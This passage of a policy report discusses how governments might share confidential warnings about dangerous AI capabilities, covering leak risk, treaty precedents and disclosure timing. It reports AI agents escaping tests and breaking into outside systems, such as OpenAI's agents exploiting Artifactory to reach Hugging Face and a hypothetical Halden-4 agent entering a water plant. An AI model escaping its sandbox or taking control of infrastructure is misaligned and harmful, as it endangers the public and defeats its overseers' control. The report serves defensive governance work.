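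Recipients will then have questions about their own equipment. The World Internet Conference proposes specialist contacts in each country, agreed deadlines for replies, and longer-term training and materials in local languages. Help on request suits unusual problems, but it depends on a few busy people. CAISI could hardly advise fifty governments in one week on its present budget. Officials also need to know enough to realise that something is wrong before they can ask for help, which is another reason to send the plain-language assessment first.

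Governments could also jointly fund a pool of analysts, perhaps attached to a relay. A team of twenty could write one assessment for a hundred countries for far less than a hundred institutes would cost, and would have less reason than the sender to play down the danger. But the team would need logs or access to models, and the US government's request in autumn 2026 to withhold models from British testers suggests that it could easily lose that access.

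Regional centres would know more about local languages and equipment. They would be easier to start in some places than in others. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, contrasts the African Union, which has a regional framework for AI, with Latin America, which has none. The experts surveyed for the project named a lack of technical knowledge and legal authority among the main barriers to acting before harm occurs. A regional centre could supply the knowledge, but Peru would still need its own laws to make a water company disconnect a pump.

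Plain-language assessments and a telephone line for questions could start almost immediately. A pool or a regional centre is worth building for the longer term, mainly because it would give poorer countries a second opinion.

### One warning in Tokyo and Lima

Suppose Japan and Peru both use the affected controller, and Norway sends each the same confidential warning about Halden-4, the invented Norwegian model that can attack water plants. In 50 test runs on a replica plant, the model took control of the pumps 14 times, always through the remote-maintenance connection, and failed whenever that connection was off.

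In Tokyo, staff at the institute ask for the transcripts and repeat the test on two models already on sale. One gets halfway through. Three days later, the staff advise Japan's cybersecurity agency against waiting for Halden-4's release, because other models may soon be able to do what Halden-4 did.

In Lima, an official opens an annex full of test scores and cannot tell whether 14 out of 50 is alarming. Without help, the message may sit in a queue for weeks. But suppose that Norway has attached this assessment:

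> Halden-4 can take over the pumps at plants that use this controller if remote maintenance is on. Find out which of your plants use it, and switch off remote maintenance there by Friday. Engineers will then have to visit the plants to adjust the pumps. We know of no attack so far. We tested only the newest version of the controller and do not know whether older versions are safer.

The official calls the water companies that morning. An engineer at one of them recognises the controller, which a local distributor sells under a different name, and finds it in eleven plants that are missing from the manufacturer's list. Peru switches off remote maintenance at those plants before Tokyo has finished its tests, and tells Norway about the other name so that it can warn the distributor's customers in neighbouring countries.

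Peru still can't check whether Norway is right. If the Norwegian testers made a mistake, engineers will spend weeks driving between plants unnecessarily, or an older controller may be vulnerable in a way nobody has mentioned. Peru could ask the Japanese institute for a second opinion, but the institute would need Norway's permission to share what it learned from the transcripts. Norway could save several days by giving that permission in the original warning.

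## Keeping a notification confidential, and when to tell the public

Norway may have good reasons to refuse. The transcripts show step by step how Halden-4 took over the pumps, so a leaked copy would help anyone who wanted to do the same. But if nobody outside Norway can discuss them, Peru has to take the warning on trust.

### Who a leak would hurt

A file like the one on Halden-4 can contain several kinds of secret, and a leak often harms people other than the sender and the recipient.

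A leak of trade secrets mostly harms the developer. If the file reveals how the invented company Nordlys Systems trained its model, competitors gain and Nordlys loses money. A reckless competitor might use the method to build something dangerous, but the leak itself would not shut down a water plant.

An unrepaired security flaw is different because Nordlys doesn't own the faulty controller. A leak would hurt the plants that use it and the people who drink their water, and most of them have never heard of Nordlys. The flaw no longer needs to be kept secret once the plants have repaired it.

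Instructions for causing harm may stay dangerous indefinitely. A software update can't protect people against a method of making a virus more contagious, and the victims could be anywhere. But recipients of a notification seldom need the instructions. A health ministry needs to know that a model can help someone make the virus, and roughly how much it helps, but not how to make it.

How a government learned something can itself be a state secret. If Norwegian intelligence learned of an intrusion from a source abroad, a careless sentence in the notice could expose that source. The recipient's reply can also contain secrets. If Peru replies that eleven of its plants use the controller, it gives a foreign government information that could help it attack them.

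Sorting a file this way lets the sender remove much of it before sending. The make of the controller is difficult to handle, because Peru cannot act without it and an attacker would start from it.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Suppose each recipient leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of n recipients leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for one recipient, for ten (the size of the network of AI safety institutes) and for the 193 members of the UN.

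| Chance that each recipient leaks | 1 recipient | 10 recipients | 193 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 85.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | over 99.9% |

These values of p are illustrations, because nobody has measured how often governments leak warnings about AI. When p is 1%, a leak becomes more likely than not once there are 69 recipients.

The choice of recipients can matter more than their number, because some governments are more likely to leak than others. Suppose nine recipients each have a 0.5% chance of leaking and the tenth has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak is 23.5%, and leaving out the tenth recipient cuts it to 4.4%.

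Leaks aren't independent either. If ten governments read a notice on one shared server and a spy breaks into it, all ten copies leak together. For a given p, this clustering makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula predicts. If either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance stays at 1% for any number of recipients. But p may also rise with n, because an official who knows that 192 other governments have the same file, and that nobody could trace a leak, may guard it less carefully.

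The risk of a leak also grows with time. If ten recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking per week, the chance of at least one leak is 9.6% after one week and about 55% after eight. Fixing a flaw quickly therefore helps keep it secret, much as telling fewer people does.

Under this formula, a middling number of recipients also seems a poor choice for a sensitive file. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, sending it to a hundred creates a 63% chance of a leak and still leaves 93 governments uninformed. It seems better to send the details to a handful of recipients who can use them, and a short notice like Norway's to everyone else. This calculation leaves out the harm that silence does to plants whose governments were told nothing.

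### Confidentiality rules in existing treaties

Article 14 of the 2001 Articles lets the state of origin withhold secrets, but the state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as possible. According to the International Law Commission, this information includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm. Norway could withhold Nordlys's training methods but would have to disclose that water plants were in danger.

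Article 14 has gaps that matter for AI. Its exception for withholding information may not cover a flaw in a foreign manufacturer's controller, which may be neither the sender's industrial secret or intellectual property nor vital to its national security. The commentary links the exception to Articles 8, 12 and 13 but doesn't mention Article 17, on emergencies, so a state would have a weaker case for withholding facts in an emergency. Article 14 also doesn't require the recipient to keep anything secret, so a sender worried about disclosure can protect itself only by sending less.

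The 1986 nuclear convention only slightly restricts what states may do with the information they receive. Under Article 5(3), they may use the fuller information about an accident without restriction unless the notifying state provided it in confidence. The convention has no rules on who may read confidential information or what happens to someone who leaks it. These limited protections were probably enough for radiation measurements, which neighbouring governments mostly want to publish.

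The IAEA's rules for its inspectors are much stricter. Under the standard safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, the agency may not pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, except its governing board and the staff who need the information for their work. It may publish summaries only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. A government can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. Norway could likewise invite Japanese testers to read the transcripts in Oslo.

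Even so, the agency's restricted reports on Iran have regularly reached journalists within hours of going to member governments. The underlying inspection data, which far fewer people see, seem to leak much less often.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and the companies wanted assurance that their processes would stay secret. The organisation that runs the convention classifies information by sensitivity and shows it only to staff who need it. As far as possible, it stores information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If the organisation's head suspects a breach, he or she must investigate, can discipline staff, and in serious cases can waive their immunity from prosecution.

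One rule in the annex would address the worry about competitors' employees on the UN scientific panel. The organisation must tell a country's government at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities in that country. An AI relay couldn't wait 30 days after an urgent message arrived, so it would have to clear its duty staff in advance and let governments object at that stage.

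A relay that adopted all of the inspectors' rules would be barred from passing information to any other state, so it could not warn Peru. Each notification therefore needs a part that the relay may forward at once and a restricted annex that it may not forward.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a standard report that government defenders could act on without learning a developer's trade secrets. It would state where the developer uses the model, what evidence the developer has of a dangerous ability and how well it guards the system. A national coordinator would send each report to one of four specialist groups, such as those for cyberattacks or for biology and chemistry, to keep the number of readers small. But the evidence could include transcripts and traces of working attacks, which could show readers how to cause harm even if the report protected trade secrets.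 Those transcripts and traces belong in the restricted annex too.

### When sending the details abroad needs a licence

A developer may need its own government's permission to send technical details to a foreign recipient, even one it trusts completely. The American restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how this could happen.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis for the order the department gave Anthropic on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from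 the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The order covered the models and access to them, not written warnings. But the export control statute defines "technology" to include information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. A working method of getting around a model's safeguards might qualify, because someone could need it to use the model for hacking, though a statement that the model can break into water plants is unlikely to. It is uncertain whether a court would agree. According to Mayer Brown, the department's claim that access to a model counts as an export is novel, and a customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court.

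The order could also have made a warning harder to prepare. Until 26 June, a foreign engineer at Anthropic would have needed a licence to run Mythos 5 and check a worrying result before the company reported it.

American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. A developer could therefore be free to post a finding on its website but need a licence to send the same finding privately to Canberra. If the finding is dangerous, sending it privately should be easier than publishing it. The rules on hacking software contain a sensible exception for people who share information to repair a flaw or respond to a cyber incident, and the department could write a similar one for notifications about AI. Until it does, it is safer for the US government to send the technical annex itself.

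Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the order came without published criteria and at first had no exemptions for allied countries, whose governments and businesses lost access without warning.

The US government was secretive with Anthropic as well. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the suspected bypass only orally. The company had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed the report to Amazon researchers and said that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the finding. But a recipient that doesn't know what the sender is worried about cannot point out a mistake.

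### Private and public messages in July 2026

The private and public messages about the attack on Hugging Face are unusually well documented. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's running account (2026) and later technical report, and JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). JFrog makes Artifactory, the software that OpenAI's agents exploited to reach the internet.

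| Date in July | Private messages | Public statements |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI tells JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory | |
| 16 | Hugging Face has already told law enforcement | Hugging Face describes the attack without knowing whose model carried it out |
| 20 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible | |
| 21 | OpenAI has by now told JFrog about the flaw used in the escape | OpenAI says that its models were responsible, but doesn't name Artifactory |
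| 27 | JFrog has told customers who run their own copies to upgrade | JFrog names Artifactory and announces a fix |
| 28 | OpenAI is contacting the owners of other services that its agents used | OpenAI names Artifactory |

Hugging Face could not have told OpenAI privately on 16 July because it did not know OpenAI was involved. Only a public post could reach a developer it couldn't identify. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day, and Hugging Face's post probably helped. The post also advised users to replace their access tokens, including those whose accounts investigators had not yet linked to the attack. It gave attackers little they could use, since Hugging Face had already fixed the flaw in its own systems.

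OpenAI told the victim a day before it told the public, and it withheld the name of the product, Artifactory, until its maker, JFrog, had a fix. That order looks right, because naming Artifactory on 21 July would have sent attackers looking for the flaw while other companies were still running the faulty version.

The private message to the manufacturer on 6 July achieved less. It was about an earlier flaw, and two days later the agents began exploiting a different one in the same software. Telling the manufacturer was the way to get the earlier flaw repaired, but it didn't warn anyone else that OpenAI's agents had started attacking the systems around them.

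Because the companies published their accounts instead of writing only to each other, outsiders could compare them and notice missing details. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* points out that OpenAI wrote of a single unknown flaw while JFrog wrote of several. At least three public vulnerability records dated 27 July credit OpenAI researchers, but neither company had confirmed that these were the flaws the agents used. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's technical report in August dated the compromise to 11–13 July.

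Publication can also prompt other developers to look for the same problem. Anthropic searched for and found Claude's three break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, and announced them at the end of July. A private message to Hugging Face would not have led to that search. But a public announcement is a bad way for the three organisations to find out, because a victim needs details that the developer shouldn't publish, and needs them before reporters start calling.

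A private notification is easier to suppress than a public one. Even if it reaches the right official, the sender and the recipient may both prefer silence, and other possible victims then never learn that they should check whether they were affected. Companies can also be slow to publish. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

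Once attackers are using a flaw, keeping it secret mostly protects them. In September 2026, attackers were reportedly exploiting a newer flaw in Artifactory. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) publicly listed the affected versions and urged users to update, without explaining how to carry out the attack. Many organisations run Artifactory on their own machines, and no government has a complete list of them, so a private notice could not have reached them all.

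Governments don't all get the same notice before publication either. In June, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant ways to bypass its safeguards, and to share its misuse reports with the government before publishing them. It made no such promise to other governments in that announcement.

### Telling the people at risk

International law gives some members of the public their own claim to information. Article 13 of the 2001 Articles requires states to give people likely to be affected by a hazardous activity, at home or abroad, relevant information about the activity, its risks and the possible harm, and then to find out their views. If a state can't reach people abroad directly, it can go through their government.

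A state that receives a confidential notice can therefore have a duty to inform the public. The International Law Commission says that an affected state should inform the people at risk after it receives a notice and before it replies. If Norway notified Peru of a planned test that could disrupt water supplies, Peru would have to tell the communities concerned and hear their views. The duty may not apply to many AI risks, because Article 13 has the same limits of scope as the rest of the Articles.

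Where Article 13 does apply, states can still keep some secrets, because Article 14 covers information for the public too. States can choose the appropriate means of informing people. Residents need to know that their water might stop and for how long, so that they can store some, but they don't need to know the make of the controller. Article 13 is also mainly about consulting people beforehand, and it sets no timetable for publishing an account of an accident.

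### The International Health Regulations

Governments have already agreed on rules for a similar problem. The International Health Regulations, which they rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, set out when a government must report a disease outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) and when the WHO may tell others.

A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report of an outbreak. It asks whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether the disease could spread to other countries, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always give notice of certain diseases, such as smallpox.

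The WHO first uses the notice to check the facts and offer help. Unless the reporting government agrees otherwise, the WHO generally can't share the information with other states until at least one of these conditions holds:

- it has declared an international emergency
- it has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the country can't carry them out
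- the movement of people or goods calls for immediate international measures

The WHO then informs other governments in confidence. It may also tell the public if other information about the outbreak is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. It must consult the country where the outbreak is before releasing anything, but that country cannot veto the release.

The regulations also let the WHO act on reports from other sources and ask a government to confirm them, which then has 24 hours to give a first reply. The WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its office in China picked up a public statement by the Wuhan health authorities about cases of pneumonia. This led the WHO to start the confidential procedure by asking the Chinese government for information on 1 January. It received some on 3 January and informed other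 governments and the public on 5 January.

The pandemic also showed why governments may hesitate to report. South Africa promptly told the WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. AI developers could draw a similar lesson from June 2026, when Amazon's findings reached the US government and Anthropic had to switch off its newest models worldwide. A deadline can't remove the fear that reporting will lead to restrictions, but governments could reduce it by promising to give written reasons for any restriction that follows a report and to review it within a few days.

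### An AI incident with an unrepaired flaw

Suppose that on Monday 3 May 2027 Nordlys discovers that an agent running Halden-4 has escaped from a test. The agent has entered the control system of a water plant in Chile through a flaw that nobody has repaired. Governments have set up a relay by then, with rules based on the health regulations. The messages might go out as follows:

- **By Tuesday 4 May:** Norway notifies the relay, which immediately tells Chile. Chile learns which plant is affected, how the agent got in, and whether it is still there. Nordlys tells the controller's manufacturer about the flaw.
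- **By Wednesday 5 May:** The relay tells the dozen or so countries whose plants use the controller to switch off remote maintenance. Every other government gets a short notice that doesn't name the controller.
- **When a fix is ready:** The manufacturer sends it to the customers it knows. A week or so later, the relay publishes the controller's name, the affected versions and the remedy.
- **Some months later:** Norway publishes a full account of the escape, without the commands that the agent used against the plant.

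This departs from the health regulations, under which the WHO can often hold a notice until a condition for sharing it has been met. Chile is already a victim and should hear at once, and the other countries that use the controller shouldn't have to wait for a second intrusion.

If the agent may have made the water unsafe, Chile should warn the plant's customers the same day. It can tell them to boil their water without revealing anything about the flaw.

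The relay would name the controller earlier if attackers had started using the flaw, if the details had leaked, or if the manufacturer had said it couldn't produce a fix. In each case, keeping quiet would no longer do much to protect the plants. Officials would consult Norway first, but Norway could delay publication by no more than a day.

Confidentiality also needs a final date, because a manufacturer or an embarrassed government might otherwise keep asking for another month. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and seven if attackers are already using it. Ninety days from 3 May would be 1 August, which is probably too long for a flaw that an AI model found, because other models may soon find it too. Thirty days seems a more reasonable limit for the public warning, even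 if the manufacturer hasn't finished the fix, because plants can still switch off remote maintenance.

The agent's commands should stay confidential for longer. Some water plants keep the same equipment for twenty years and rarely update it, so some will still have the flaw long after a fix exists. Outside experts could read the commands under a secrecy agreement and publish their opinion of Norway's account. A registry like the one scientists proposed in October 2026 could hold the rest of the record, with a date when someone must reassess whether the commands are still dangerous.
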